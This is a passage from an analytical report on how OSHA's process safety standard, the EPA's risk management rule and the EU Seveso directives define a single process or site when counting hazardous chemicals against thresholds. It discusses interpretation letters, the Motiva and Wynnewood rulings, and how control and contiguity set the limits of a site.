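The connection need not be permanent. If workers attach a hose between two tanks for an hour once a month, the owner must count the tanks together all month. While the hose is attached, a rupture in one tank or a break in the hose could affect both tanks. Nothing can pass between them for the rest of the month, but the owner must count the largest quantity connected at any one time, just as a stock that rises and falls is counted at its peak.

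OSHA takes the same position. Its 2024 instructions to inspectors, reproduced in AKOSH's *Program Directive No. 24-04* (2024), treat a tank as part of a process even if hoses connect it only occasionally. In an earlier interpretation letter, OSHA (1995) said an employer had to count supply tanks even though a section of the supply line was removed while the process was running, which left the tanks unconnected.

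The EPA does not let owners count on automatic shutoff valves to keep most of the stock in place during an accident, because they must assume that the valves will fail. Union Carbide, a chemical company, put a stronger case to OSHA, in which the pipe between two vessels had two closed valves with a vent to the open air between them. The company pointed out that another OSHA standard accepts this arrangement as a way to isolate equipment. OSHA (1995) replied that the vessels were still interconnected. It assumed a reasonable probability that an event such as an explosion would affect both vessels despite the valves.

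The safety standard requires employers to maintain controls such as valves. If a valve could take a tank out of the standard, the standard would no longer require the employer to inspect that valve, and it might become less reliable. The drawback of OSHA's approach is that an employer with two well-kept valves and a vent must count the same quantity of chemical as an employer with an open pipe. The difference matters only later, in the hazard analysis.

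Vessels and equipment connected by a pipe count as one process even if the pipe is underground. OSHA's instructions describe a plant that fills gas bottles for barbecues. It keeps more than 10,000 lb of liquefied petroleum gas in an isolated tank farm and pumps it underground to a filling building, so the tanks and the filling equipment form one process. The plant keeps its full bottles in an open-sided building away from both. This store could be a covered process on its own if it held enough gas, but each bottle holds less than 20 lb, so it would take more than 500 bottles to reach the 10,000 lb threshold.

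A connection can also cancel an exemption. OSHA normally exempts hydrocarbon fuel that an employer uses only as workplace fuel. In one of OSHA's examples, an employer burns propane in a unit that cleans a polluted gas stream, and vent piping connects the unit to a covered process. Because of that piping, the propane loses its exemption and the standard covers the propane tanks too.

OSHA's position on connected vessels that stand very far apart is less clear. In response to a question about several connected systems spread across one worksite, OSHA (1994) named proximity as a further factor in deciding where a process ends. But in its 2007 interpretation, OSHA presumes that all parts of a connected process can take part in a release, which leaves little room for considering proximity.

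### Twelve tanks of chlorine

In 1995 a lawyer in Oregon wrote to OSHA about a client's plan to store chlorine in twelve tanks and pump from one tank at a time. Each tank would hold 1,200 lb, below the PSM standard's 1,500 lb threshold. The lawyer argued that the standard should not apply because there was no reasonably foreseeable probability of an accident releasing more than the threshold.

OSHA (1995) disagreed. It found that the drawings clearly showed the tanks were interconnected, even though only one would supply chlorine at a time. Together they would hold 14,400 lb, more than nine times the threshold. OSHA also noted that the plan raised the containers off the floor to keep them out of leaked chlorine, which showed that the designers thought a leak was possible. It explained that the threshold determines whether the standard applies and is not the amount that would have to escape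 in an accident.

The lawyer had a point, because his argument was close to OSHA's own. In 1990 the agency had justified counting by process on the ground that what matters is how much could escape at one time. If only one tank could drain at a time, a broken pipe might release no more than 1,200 lb. But OSHA used that reasoning to design the rule, and does not let each employer apply it to its own tanks. If it did, an employer could exempt itself from the standard by forecasting a small enough worst-case accident, much as under the API test that OSHA had rejected.

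OSHA has kept this view. Its 2024 instructions cite the chlorine letter to support the rule that the likelihood of a release does not affect whether the standard applies.

### Vessels with no connection

To decide whether unconnected vessels count as one process, an owner has to predict accidents. The EPA suggests asking whether a release from one container could lead to a release from another, for example whether fire from a burst propane cylinder would spread to the cylinders beside it. The owner should also ask whether an outside event, such as a fire, an explosion, a collapsing rack or a vehicle crash, could open several containers at once. If one accident could credibly release a threshold quantity, the owner has to count the vessels together.

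Flammable substances often meet this test because fire spreads. A leak from one tank of toxic gas does not normally make the next one leak, unless the first tank explodes and throws metal fragments into the second. But a fire that starts elsewhere can break open both tanks, and the EPA tells owners to assume that such a fire or explosion could happen.

OSHA's instructions illustrate the difference with two pairs of tanks, one containing propane and the other ammonia. Each tank holds 8,000 lb and stands in a dike, a walled basin large enough to hold the tank's contents. Each pair's dikes share a wall. In the propane pair, a leak from one tank will probably form a cloud of vapour that ignites and damages the other tank, so the employer has one process of 16,000 lb and the standard applies. In the ammonia pair, OSHA sees no reasonable way for a leak from one tank to cause a leak from the other,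 so the employer has two processes of 8,000 lb, both below the threshold of 10,000 lb.

OSHA's ammonia answer is hard to reconcile with the EPA's questions. OSHA considered only whether a leak from one tank would cause a leak from the other, and did not mention a fire from elsewhere or a truck hitting both tanks. Its answer seems safe to rely on only if nothing near the tanks could burn, explode or crash into them. An employer with two ammonia tanks beside a fuel store should not rely on it, especially as OSHA did consider an outside fire when it dealt with toxic cylinders in a warehouse.

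Owners can count unconnected vessels separately if certain barriers stand between them. The EPA accepts fire walls and barricades that would contain the blast from an explosion, but the owner must still add up all the vessels on the same side. Owners may not assume that the fire brigade will stop a fire from spreading. The EPA asks them to imagine that the brigade arrives late, that the water supply fails, or that the firefighters decide it is safer to let the fire burn out.

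OSHA accepts well-designed, reliable passive safeguards, which work without any person or machine having to act. Examples include distance, blast-resistant walls, drainage and dikes. OSHA does not accept sprinklers, self-closing fire doors or operating procedures. A fire wall with a door is a doubtful case because an employer can rely on the wall but not on the door closing.

A passive safeguard also has to stop the accident in question. The dikes around the two propane tanks would hold all the liquid, but they would not stop a burning cloud of vapour. If a pipe connects two vessels, a blast wall between them does not change the count, because OSHA lets employers rely on passive safeguards only for unconnected equipment. Following building and fire codes is not enough either. The warehouse full of aerosol cans in OSHA's example complied with both, and the employer still had to count all the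 gas in the cans together.

### How far apart is far enough?

Neither EPA nor OSHA sets a distance at which vessels count as separate processes. EPA's *Process identification and distance between vessels* explains that two vessels at opposite ends of a large warehouse might be one process if a fire could engulf the whole building. The same distance outdoors might be enough to make them separate. It suggests that owners consult the local fire department and then use their professional judgement. OSHA has no standard method for working out a safe distance and tells employers to consider the chemicals, quantities, operating conditions and site layout.

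One OSHA case shows that indoor vessels can count as one process even when they are far apart. A plant used anhydrous hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical with a threshold of 1,000 lb, to treat plastic bottles. It stored the chemical on two racks at least 120 feet apart, on opposite sides of an open warehouse. Each rack held twelve 80 lb cylinders, for a total of 960 lb, which was 40 lb below the threshold.

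OSHA counted the two racks of cylinders as a single process, with a total of 1,920 lb, because a fire that engulfed the warehouse would burst the cylinders on both. The employer could not treat each cylinder as a separate process just because it met federal transport standards. OSHA added that distance was unlikely to be the deciding factor inside an open warehouse.

A fixed distance would be easier to apply and check, but no single figure would work everywhere, since a gap of 120 feet might be ample in a yard but useless under one roof. Without a fixed distance, two careful employers with the same layout can reach different conclusions, and an employer that wants to avoid the standard has some room to find reasons. According to Bloomberg Law's *New OSHA Chemical Safety Directive Draws Criticism Over Clarity*, some workplace safety lawyers complained that the 2024 instructions collected 30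 years of OSHA's letters in one document without clarifying the vague parts.

### Tanks that link other tanks

Two vessels too far apart to endanger each other directly can still count as one process because of other vessels between them. In an example from the EPA's guidance, two vessels each hold slightly less than the threshold quantity of the same substance. They are a considerable distance apart, but the vessels between them hold other regulated substances above their thresholds. The owner may have to treat all the vessels as one process.

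Suppose a chemical plant keeps 9,000 lb of butane, as a raw material, in a tank at each end of a yard. The EPA's threshold for butane is 10,000 lb. If the yard between the tanks is empty and no fire could cross it, the owner has two processes of 9,000 lb each and the rule does not apply. If the plant then installs a tank with 20,000 lb of propane between them, close enough for a fire there to reach both butane tanks, all three tanks become one process. That process contains 18,000 lb of butane, which is above the threshold, although the butane tanks are unchanged.

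The propane tank would fall under the rule by itself, because the EPA's threshold for propane is also 10,000 lb. It affects how the butane is counted because it could spread a fire to both ends of the yard. A large store of unregulated fuel could do the same, although the EPA's example mentions only regulated substances. The agency's question about outside events should then lead to the same result, since one fire could again open both butane tanks.

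Joining vessels into one process does not mean adding together the substances in them. The EPA places the butane and the propane in the same process but never adds one to the other. Sharing a process can still increase an owner's duties, even when the quantities are not in doubt. EPA's *Applicability of program levels and prevention program requirements for co-located vessels* gives the example of a tank of 1,000,000 lb of toluene diisocyanate, a toxic chemical that OSHA's standard does not cover. On its own, the tank would be in the middle of the RMP rule's three levels of duty, but it stands close to chlorine equipment that is in the highest level and is also subject to PSM. If one accident could involve both chemicals, both are subject to PSM and to the highest level of the RMP rule.

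### Equipment that holds no listed chemical

A covered process can include equipment that contains none of the chemical. OSHA gives the example of a system that feeds nitrogen into the space above the flammable liquid in two storage tanks. If the nitrogen failed, an explosive mixture could form there, so the system is part of the process. The EPA treats systems that supply cooling water, steam and electricity the same way. If a fault in such equipment could cause a release, or make one harder to deal with, the owner's safety programme has to cover it.

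Union Carbide's letter to OSHA also described a plant that made plastic in two separate areas. One contained flammable or listed chemicals above the threshold, while the other contained none and was far enough away that a fire or explosion was unlikely to affect it. A pipe carried plastic pellets from one to the other by air, and no listed chemical could get into it. OSHA answered that the pipe made the whole plant a single process, but added that the standard's practical requirements vary from process to process.

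OSHA's 2024 instructions are less strict, and allow an employer to leave downstream equipment outside the boundary if it holds less than a threshold quantity and the employer's analysis shows that it could not cause a release or hamper the response to one. The second half of the plastics plant would probably qualify. Excluding it would not change the count, since it contains no listed chemical, but the employer would have much less equipment to inspect and document.

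The EPA also lets owners divide a covered process into units for practical purposes, such as analysing the storage tanks and the reactors separately or giving them different maintenance programmes. The owner still counts everything in the process against the threshold.

### Who decides, and what to write down

Under both rules, the company first decides which vessels count as one process. EPA guidance on drums in several storage areas requires a sound technical and scientific basis for that decision, and the owner should be able to document that basis. A company subject to both rules normally uses the same process boundaries for both. If a site is complicated and OSHA's standard does not apply, the EPA suggests asking the authority that enforces the RMP rule for advice.

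OSHA also leaves the decision to the employer. In its reply to Union Carbide, it suggested that the team carrying out the hazard analysis could independently check the result. That helps when a company has drawn the boundary of a covered process too narrowly, but not when it has wrongly decided that it has no covered process, because PSM then does not require a hazard analysis.

The US Department of Energy (2004) notes in a handbook for its contractors that the PSM standard requires no specific documents on how an employer decided which processes are covered. But OSHA's instructions require an employer who claims to be below the threshold to be prepared to demonstrate it. An employer with several small stocks would therefore be wise to keep a site plan with distances, a record of the largest amount in each vessel, a list of every pipe and hose that ever connects the vessels, and its reasons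 for thinking that a fire would not spread.

Regulators may not learn of a mistake until an inspection or an accident. Employers do not register with OSHA, even if the standard applies to them, and an owner with no covered process files no plan under the RMP rule. The owner may still have to report its chemicals under other laws, such as the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Those reports can show that a site holds a large total, but an inspector would still need to know how the vessels are arranged.

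OSHA's letters and instructions explain the standard but cannot add duties to it, so the outcome of a dispute between a company and the agency depends on the standard's definition of "process."

Neither agency has proposed to change that definition in its recent rulemaking. The EPA's February 2026 proposal would instead delete the definition of a natural hazard and revise that of a retail facility. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reports that the rule was still a proposal in August. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* reports that the EPA expected to publish a final rule in late 2026. OSHA has long had a revision of the PSM standard on its agenda. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* lists it among the long-term actions, meaning that OSHA expects to take no new regulatory step on it within 12 months.

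## How have American tribunals drawn the edge of a process?

An employer that disagrees with OSHA about where a process ends can contest the citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), a federal body independent of OSHA, and then appeal to a federal court. Two oil companies contested citations over equipment piped to a process that PSM already covered. Motiva Enterprises won in 2006 over a propane loading terminal, and Wynnewood Refining lost in 2020 over a steam boiler.

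### The propane terminal

OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Motiva Enterprises, LLC* (2006) concerned a refinery in Delaware City, Delaware, that stored propane in seven tanks. Each tank could hold up to 100,000 lb and normally held more than the 10,000 lb threshold. Pipes carried the propane over a wire fence to a terminal next door, run by a different division of the company. Customers filled their own tanker trucks there by attaching a hose, entering the amount they wanted and starting the pump. About 39,000 lb could flow into a truck in half an hour, but the pipes between the tanks and the terminal could not hold 10,000 lb at once.

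OSHA cited Motiva in November 2002 for breaching several PSM requirements, including the one for written operating procedures, and proposed a penalty of $2,500. Motiva disputed only whether the standard applied to the terminal. According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, the company argued that a connecting pipe was not enough and that OSHA also had to show that an accident at the terminal could involve the refinery's tanks in a release, or the other way round. An administrative law judge rejected this argument in 2003, holding that storing, piping and loading the propane were a single activity, and that the definition of a process depends more on activity than on location.

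OSHRC reversed his decision because of the phrase "on site in one location", which the standard does not define. The phrase is part of the PSM threshold for flammable substances, which is 10,000 lb in a process. OSHA argued that the propane fit the phrase because the pipes made the tanks and the terminal a single process. OSHRC objected that this reading gave the phrase no meaning of its own. It noted that the parallel provision for listed toxic chemicals does not contain the phrase, and that OSHA never discussed it in the preamble (the explanation published with the rule).

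OSHRC did not supply a meaning either, leaving that to OSHA as the policymaker. It vacated the citations because OSHA had offered no workable interpretation and the agreed facts were insufficient. Those facts did not include the distance between the tanks and the terminal or show whether a release at one could involve the other. OSHRC said such evidence might have helped. It declined to decide whether the tanks and the terminal were a single process, so Motiva won without a ruling that a connecting pipe is insufficient to make them one.

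### OSHA's interpretation of 2007

OSHA responded less than nine months later, in June 2007, with its official interpretation of the standard, which earlier sections have used. Under that interpretation, a chemical is "on site in one location" if it is within contiguous areas controlled by one employer or a group of affiliated employers, and if the vessels holding it there are connected or close enough to be involved in the same release.

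The second part repeats the definition of a process. OSHA admitted this and said some redundancy was inevitable. According to OSHA, the phrase's one separate function is to exclude any chemical beyond the employer's perimeter, such as propane in a truck or pipeline outside the property. That exclusion would not have helped Motiva, whose tanks and terminal were on adjoining land.

In the interpretation, OSHA also addressed the missing evidence, saying that it must prove a joint release is possible for unconnected vessels but not for connected ones. On this view, OSHA could have cited the same terminal again without measuring its distance from the tanks.

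OSHRC had invited OSHA to interpret the phrase and had promised to review the result with the usual deference. But an agency cannot use an interpretation to rewrite its rule, so OSHA still needed support in the text and history of the standard. For the history, it relied partly on comments companies had made before the final rule. AT&T, for example, had suggested defining the threshold quantity as the maximum amount in a process "(or connected processes)". That comment supports adding up the chemicals in connected vessels, but it is little evidence about connected equipment with no chemical in it, which was the issue in the next case.

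### The boiler at Wynnewood

The refinery in Wynnewood, Oklahoma, had four boilers supplying a shared steam system. A witness said the Wickes boiler contributed the most and called it the "workhorse of the plant for steam". It stood about 100 feet from the reactor column of the fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline. The boiler's steam drove pumps and turbines and, during an emergency shutdown, cleared hydrocarbons out of part of the cracking unit. The boiler burned natural gas and waste gas from the refinery's units.

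On 28 September 2012, during a maintenance shutdown, workers were starting the boiler on natural gas alone. Too much gas entered the firebox and the boiler exploded. One worker died immediately and another 28 days later.

In OSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Wynnewood Refining Co., LLC* (2019), the commissioners upheld eleven PSM violations involving the boiler, with penalties of $56,000. One commissioner described some of them in a separate opinion. The company's operating procedures did not give the minimum and maximum gas pressure at the burner. It had no written procedure for testing the system that shut off the gas when the air flow was too low. It had also failed to review changes to the start-up, including how long workers purged the firebox before trying to light the pilot. These failings concerned the operation that killed the two men, but they violated the PSM standard only if the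 boiler was part of a process.

Everyone agreed that the cracking unit and the alkylation unit, which also handled flammable substances, were covered processes. Gas from both units flowed through pipes to the boiler, and steam from the boiler flowed back to them. Wynnewood argued that these links were too indirect to count. OSHRC disagreed. Citing a dictionary, it reasoned that "connect" describes a direct link, while a group of things can be "interconnected" even if some of the links between them are indirect.

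The distinction is slight, because the dictionary that OSHRC quoted defines "connect" as joining things "by means of something intervening", which sounds like an indirect link.

OSHRC also found that the boiler's location was enough to make it part of the process. The explosion had thrown a ladder and a platform 40 feet into an operators' shelter. OSHA's expert testified that the blast would have been worse if the boiler had been under pressure, and that an accident there could damage other pipes and vessels. Wynnewood argued that OSHA had to prove that a catastrophic release was probable. OSHRC replied that the standard requires only that a chemical "could be involved in a potential release". The burden of proof that OSHA accepted in 2007 is not hard to meet for vessels this close together.

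### What does "such that" describe?

Wynnewood appealed to the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Oklahoma and five other states. One of its arguments concerned the grammar of the definition. The definition covers vessels "which are interconnected" and separate vessels "which are located such that" a release might involve a listed chemical. OSHA applies the "such that" condition only to the separate vessels. Wynnewood argued that it applies to both kinds, so OSHA would have to show that a connected vessel also posed a risk of release.

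In *Scalia v. Wynnewood Refining* (2020), the Tenth Circuit majority agreed with OSHA. It reasoned that the condition must modify "located", because "separate vessels which are located" is incomplete without it, while "vessels which are interconnected" is already complete. OSHRC had given the same reason and added that the repeated "which" sets up two separate conditions.

The majority's reading is the more natural one, but the text is less clear than the majority claimed. A phrase at the end of a list can apply to both items even if only the second needs it. In "wires which are twisted and pipes which are placed so that they touch", "so that they touch" could describe the wires as well as the pipes. API 750, the industry guide that OSHA drew on, applied a single test to connected equipment and equipment that was merely close. But Wynnewood's reading gives connected and unconnected vessels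 the same test, which leaves little reason to mention them separately.

Heather MacDougall, OSHRC's chairman in 2019, thought the definition too badly drafted to have a plain meaning, because it uses "which" where correct grammar requires "that". She accepted OSHA's reading anyway, because she found it reasonable and the agency had held it consistently.

The EPA's version of the definition avoids most of this trouble. Both agencies call the two versions identical, but the EPA's uses "that" instead of "which" and "or" instead of "and", and it puts commas around the part about separate vessels. The commas make OSHA's reading much easier to accept. They suggest that the EPA read the definition that way when it copied the text in 1996, but they cannot prove what OSHA meant in 1992.

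### Must the vessel contain a chemical?

Wynnewood also argued that the boiler could not be part of a process because it contained no highly hazardous chemical. The boiler burned flammable gas, but neither side claimed on appeal that it contained a highly hazardous chemical as defined by the standard. The majority relied on the first sentence of the definition, under which a process is "any activity involving a highly hazardous chemical". Those words do not require each vessel in the activity to contain the chemical. Wynnewood conceded that the text did not explicitly require this, and relied on the standard's preamble and purpose. The majority declined to consider either because it found the text clear.

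Judge Bacharach dissented. He read the first sentence of the definition as covering an activity that involves a chemical, along with the equipment used in it, and the second as defining when several vessels form a single process. OSHA and OSHRC had relied only on the second sentence, so he thought the court should decide the case on that sentence alone.

He found the second sentence unclear by itself and turned to the preamble, where OSHA explained that it had added the sentence so that employers would treat connected and nearby vessels "containing a highly hazardous chemical" as one process and add their contents together. A boiler full of water holds no highly hazardous chemical to count. The OSHA official who had decided that the standard covered the boiler also testified that he believed a vessel would need to contain a hazardous chemical or something flammable.

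The dissent is convincing about the purpose of the second sentence. Its reading would still have allowed PSM to cover boilers, because Judge Bacharach accepted that the first sentence can cover equipment with no chemical in it. In 2015, in a case against Delek Refining, OSHRC had applied the first sentence to a unit that kept hazardous vapours out of a control room, and another federal appeals court upheld that part of the decision. The judge who first heard the Wynnewood case relied on the Delek decision, but OSHRC relied on the connection and the location instead.

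The first sentence would probably have covered the Wickes boiler too, because the cracking unit used its steam, including in emergencies. OSHA could then have won without treating a physical connection as enough.

### Counting a chemical and carrying the duties

The second sentence caused so much trouble because people use it to answer two questions: how much of a chemical the employer must count towards the threshold, and which equipment the employer must inspect, document and train people to use once the process has passed the threshold. OSHA's letter about twelve chlorine tanks in Oregon, described in the previous section, was about how much to count, while Motiva and Wynnewood were about which equipment the employer's duties covered.

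| Dispute | Equipment in dispute | Did the rest of the process reach the threshold without it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine tanks in Oregon | Eleven more tanks connected to the first | No, one tank would hold 1,200 lb against a threshold of 1,500 lb | OSHA counted all twelve tanks |
| Motiva | Propane loading terminal | Yes, each refinery tank normally held more than 10,000 lb | OSHA had not shown that the standard applied to the terminal |
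| Wynnewood | Steam boiler | Yes, the two units were already covered processes | The standard applied to the boiler |

A broad reading of "interconnected" brings more equipment into a process that is already covered, but when no process has reached the threshold, it could combine small stocks that have nothing to do with each other.

Suppose a plant uses propane as a raw material in two units at opposite ends of its site. Each unit holds 6,000 lb, no propane passes between them, and no fire or explosion could reach both. A single boiler heats both units with steam. If an indirect link through steam pipes counts as interconnection, the two units and the boiler are one process with 12,000 lb, and PSM applies. Without the steam pipes, the plant would have two processes of 6,000 lb each, and PSM would not apply.

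Neither tribunal in Wynnewood considered such a case, because the cracking and alkylation units were over the threshold by themselves. Counting the two propane stocks together would conflict with OSHA's assurance in 1990 that employers need not add up small amounts scattered around a plant. Steam, water and power lines reach most parts of a large site, so this way of counting would come close to Seveso's, which covers the whole establishment, but with far lower thresholds.

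EPA guidance avoids the problem by taking the questions in order. The owner first adds up the regulated substance in vessels connected by pipes or hoses that transfer it. Steam pipes do not transfer propane, so the two units stay separate, with 6,000 lb each. The owner considers connected equipment that carries none of the substance only if a process passes the threshold. The owner can leave that equipment out if analysis shows it could neither cause a release nor interfere with efforts to limit one.

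The Wickes boiler at Wynnewood would probably be part of the process under the EPA's test as well, but because of the danger rather than the pipe connection. OSHRC accepted expert evidence that an accident at the boiler could damage nearby pipes and vessels, and the cracking unit needed the boiler's steam in an emergency shutdown.

The weakness of this approach is that the owner carries out the analysis and saves money by finding no danger. Even after the explosion, Wynnewood maintained that the boiler could not have caused a release, and pointed out that the blast had damaged no process equipment. An owner who believed that beforehand would have left the boiler out of the process. OSHA's presumption about connected equipment prevents owners from excluding equipment on the strength of such a belief, but it also covers some equipment that is harmless.

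### Where does a connection stop?

OSHA's presumption is a problem for the oil industry because pipes connect so much of a refinery. At Wynnewood, the steam system linked the boiler to virtually every process in the refinery. The company called OSHA's reading expansive and argued that a physical connection alone should not be enough. If it is enough, an employer could follow the pipes from a covered unit to the boiler, then to the water treatment plant and on to the office radiators, and the definition provides no stopping point.

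The American Petroleum Institute had already told OSHA (2008) that it believed the standard did not apply specifically to utilities such as steam, nitrogen and electricity. After OSHRC's decision, a commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, warned of significantly higher compliance costs and noted that OSHA had used letters to limit the meaning of "interconnected" for the previous twenty years.

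In one of those letters, OSHA (1997) explained that it excludes harmless equipment downstream of a covered process, much as the EPA does. If equipment contained no hazardous chemical but could cause a release or hamper the response to one, "various elements" of the standard would apply, depending on the employer's analysis. The radiators would be outside the process, and the boiler might need a hazard analysis and maintenance procedures.

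The exclusion gives the industry a stopping point, and OSHA kept it in the instructions to inspectors that took effect in 2024, more than three years after the court's ruling. But the exclusion is only OSHA's policy. The Tenth Circuit read the text of the standard to mean that a connection alone is enough to make equipment part of a process, so OSHA could narrow or withdraw the exclusion without amending the standard. An employer that had relied on the old letters might then argue that it had no fair notice of the change. Putting the exclusion in the standard would be safer for employers and clearer for inspectors.

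The Tenth Circuit's ruling is narrower than OSHRC's. The court held that an interconnected vessel need not contain a hazardous chemical or pose a proven risk of release. It did not decide how indirect a connection can be, including whether a shared steam system is enough, because Wynnewood challenged OSHRC's finding on that point only in its reply brief, which the court held was too late. The court also did not review OSHRC's finding about the boiler's location.

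### The standing of the 2007 interpretation

In the Wynnewood litigation, OSHA argued that when vessels are connected, it need not prove that they could be involved in a joint release. OSHRC and the Tenth Circuit both agreed, and neither needed OSHA's 2007 interpretation to do so. OSHRC relied on the text and cited the interpretation as further evidence that Wynnewood had fair notice. Only its chairman gave the interpretation weight in deciding what the definition meant. The Tenth Circuit also relied on the text and said it did not need to consider whether to defer to OSHA.

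Nobody at Wynnewood argued that the boiler was on a different site from the cracking unit, so the other half of the interpretation, on the meaning of "on site in one location", was not in dispute. Another case like Motiva's, with a fence between two businesses and a pipe running over it, would be a better test.

The Tenth Circuit's ruling does not bind federal appeals courts in other regions, including those that cover Delaware and the large refineries of Texas and Louisiana. A judge in one of those courts could adopt the dissent's view that the second sentence covers only vessels that contain a hazardous chemical. OSHA would have a stronger case if it also relied on the first sentence and showed how the employer used the equipment in the process.

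## Where does one site end and the next begin?

OSHA and the EPA count the contents of connected or neighbouring vessels together only within one site, and a Seveso operator adds up stocks only within one establishment. The boundaries of a site or establishment depend on who controls the stock as well as where it is. If a neighbouring tank belongs to an unrelated company, its contents do not normally count towards the threshold, even if one fire would destroy both tanks.

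### One location under one operator

The European Union's current directive defines an establishment as the "whole location under the control of an operator". An establishment may contain several installations. An installation is a technical unit that makes, uses, handles or stores dangerous substances, and it includes the pipes, warehouses, jetties and private railway sidings that serve it. A company with a reactor hall, a tank farm and a warehouse on one site therefore has one establishment and counts the dangerous substances in all three.

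The operator is the person or company that operates or controls the establishment or an installation. Member states may extend the term to anyone with delegated power over the technical running of the plant. Ownership of the land or the goods is not part of the definition. If a chemical maker pays a storage company to keep 40 tonnes of its product in a warehouse that the storage company runs, the 40 tonnes count towards the storage company's total, not the maker's.

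Who controls the stocks can matter more than how far apart they are. Two companies with 8 tonnes of chlorine each in adjoining yards are both below the lower-tier threshold of 10 tonnes. If one bought the other and ran the yards as a single site, that site would hold 16 tonnes and be a lower-tier establishment, even though no chlorine had moved. A practical reason for counting the two companies' stocks separately is that neither company can inspect the other's valves or train its staff, so a law that added the stocks together would also have to settle which company was responsible for them.

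The directive does not define "location" or set a distance at which two plots become separate. This leaves some doubt about whether two plots run by one operator count as one site when a road or another company's land lies between them.

### The 500-metre rule

The first Seveso directive, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982), applied its thresholds to each installation, or to a group of the same manufacturer's installations if they were so close together that one could foreseeably worsen an accident at another. It treated installations less than about 500 metres apart as that close.

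The 500 metres were a minimum. A manufacturer had to count installations within that distance together, even if it argued that a fire would never spread between them. It could count installations farther apart separately only if the gap was wide enough to prevent one from aggravating an accident at another. This second condition was a physical test like the one that OSHA and the EPA use for unconnected vessels.

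The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 88/610/EEC* (1988) kept the 500-metre rule when it rewrote the annex on storage, but dropped the word "approximately" before the distance. The second Seveso directive, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), removed the rule. It replaced groups of installations with the "establishment", defined as the whole area under an operator's control. Seveso III later changed "area" to "location".

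The Council said it turned to whole establishments because the first directive relied on a list of industrial installations. A list that left out installations with identical hazards could let sources of major accidents escape regulation. But the Council did not mention the 500 metres in any of the recitals, which set out its reasons.

Two ammonia stores of 40 tonnes each illustrate the effect of the change. Under the 1982 directive, the basic safety duties for separate storage started at 60 tonnes of ammonia. The lower tier of Seveso III starts at 50 tonnes.

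| Position of the two stores | 1982 directive | Seveso III |
|---|---|---|
| One company, 300 metres apart, with another company's land between them | 80 tonnes together, so the duties apply | Probably two locations of 40 tonnes, so the directive does not apply |
| One company, 2 kilometres apart on one very large site | Two stocks of 40 tonnes, unless one store could aggravate an accident at the other | 80 tonnes together, so the site is lower tier |
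| Two unrelated companies, side by side | Two stocks of 40 tonnes | Two stocks of 40 tonnes |

The old rule matched the physical danger more closely in the first two cases, since an accident is more likely to spread 300 metres than 2 kilometres. The new rule is easier to check, because an authority can usually see from a site plan what an operator controls. Neither rule helps with the third case, which is the most dangerous.

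### The EPA's tests for a single site

An American owner still counts one process at a time, but under the RMP rule a process cannot extend beyond the stationary source. According to the EPA, operations belong to the same source if they are in the same industrial group, on contiguous property and under common control. Congress wrote these tests into the Clean Air Act, so the EPA cannot drop any of them.

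The industrial group is the first three digits of the code that North American statistical agencies give to each kind of business. Chemical manufacturing is 325 and waste treatment is 562. An operation that mainly supports another on the same site is put in that operation's group, so a chemical company's waste plant is part of the chemical works if it mainly treats waste from those works.

The EPA also gives the example of a company with a petrochemical plant next to its oil refinery. The two are in different groups, so the company has two sources and must file two risk management plans. If the chemical plant used most of the refinery's production, they would be a single source.

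This test has little to do with how far an accident would spread. Suppose the refinery and the chemical plant each hold 6,000 lb of butane, as a raw material, in vessels joined by a pipe. A fire could involve all 12,000 lb, which is more than the 10,000 lb threshold. If the two plants are separate sources, the company apparently has two stocks of 6,000 lb under the RMP rule and no duties for either. OSHA's interpretation of the PSM standard contains no such test, so the company would have one process of 12,000 lb under that standard.

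Contiguous property means property that adjoins. A public road or railway between two plots does not separate them. But the EPA treats two plants as separate sources if they share only a strip of land with a pipeline in it, even if the pipeline carries a regulated chemical from one to the other. The owner must file a plan for each plant that has a covered process.

OSHA reads "contiguous" more broadly than EPA does. It notes, citing a 1997 case about another of its standards, that the word can mean touching or merely nearby. Two plots separated by a narrow strip of someone else's land might therefore be one area under PSM but two sources under the RMP rule. OSHA still expects the boundaries under the two rules to be similar.

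### A supplier next to its customer

The control test matters most where companies share a site. Many chemical plants buy a gas or raw material from a supplier that has built its own unit inside their fence and delivers by pipe. Under the definition of a process, the pipe would make the supplier's and customer's vessels part of the same process.

The EPA considered a supplier that was connected by pipe to a larger company and had a covered process of its own. The supplier asked why the larger company could not include that process in its plan. The agency answered that the two companies had separate stationary sources, because the same person did not control both, so each had to file its own plan despite the pipe. The company that owns and maintains the pipe should probably count its contents, or the companies can divide the contents at the valve or meter where the customer takes ownership.

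When the supplier is already above the threshold, this mostly determines which company does the paperwork. If their stocks are smaller, the same reasoning can leave both companies outside the rule. A supplier and a customer with 8,000 lb of butane each would both be below the threshold, but a single company with the same equipment would have a covered process of 16,000 lb. The general duty clause would still require both companies to operate safely, but neither would have to file a plan or run the detailed prevention programme.

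Land ownership does not affect where one source ends and the next begins. If a company leases part of its site to another and both have covered processes, each has its own source, even if they share an emergency team. If two companies set up a joint venture to run a process, the joint venture files the plan. If the joint venture is a subsidiary, the plan names its parent company.

OSHA's limit to one employer or a "group of affiliated employers" works much like the EPA's test, and OSHA applies it to all chemicals covered by PSM, both toxic and flammable. A company cannot avoid the standard by putting its second tank in a sister company's name. An unrelated supplier would normally fall outside the group, as it does under the EPA's test.

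OSHA did not define "affiliated", so a joint venture owned equally by two companies might be affiliated with both, one or neither. If one of the owners also runs the plant next door, its affiliation with the joint venture could determine whether that plant and the joint venture must count their connected stocks together. The EPA's phrase, "persons under common control", gives more guidance but does not settle the case of equal owners either.

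The three regimes therefore share a weakness. Each has rules to stop a company from dividing a stock among its own tanks, but none counts the part of the stock that an independent company holds.

### Railcars, trucks and goods in transit

Dangerous goods also arrive and leave by road and rail, and a truck or railcar can hold more than the tank it fills. All three regimes exclude goods in transport, which other laws cover, so they need to specify when transport ends and storage begins.

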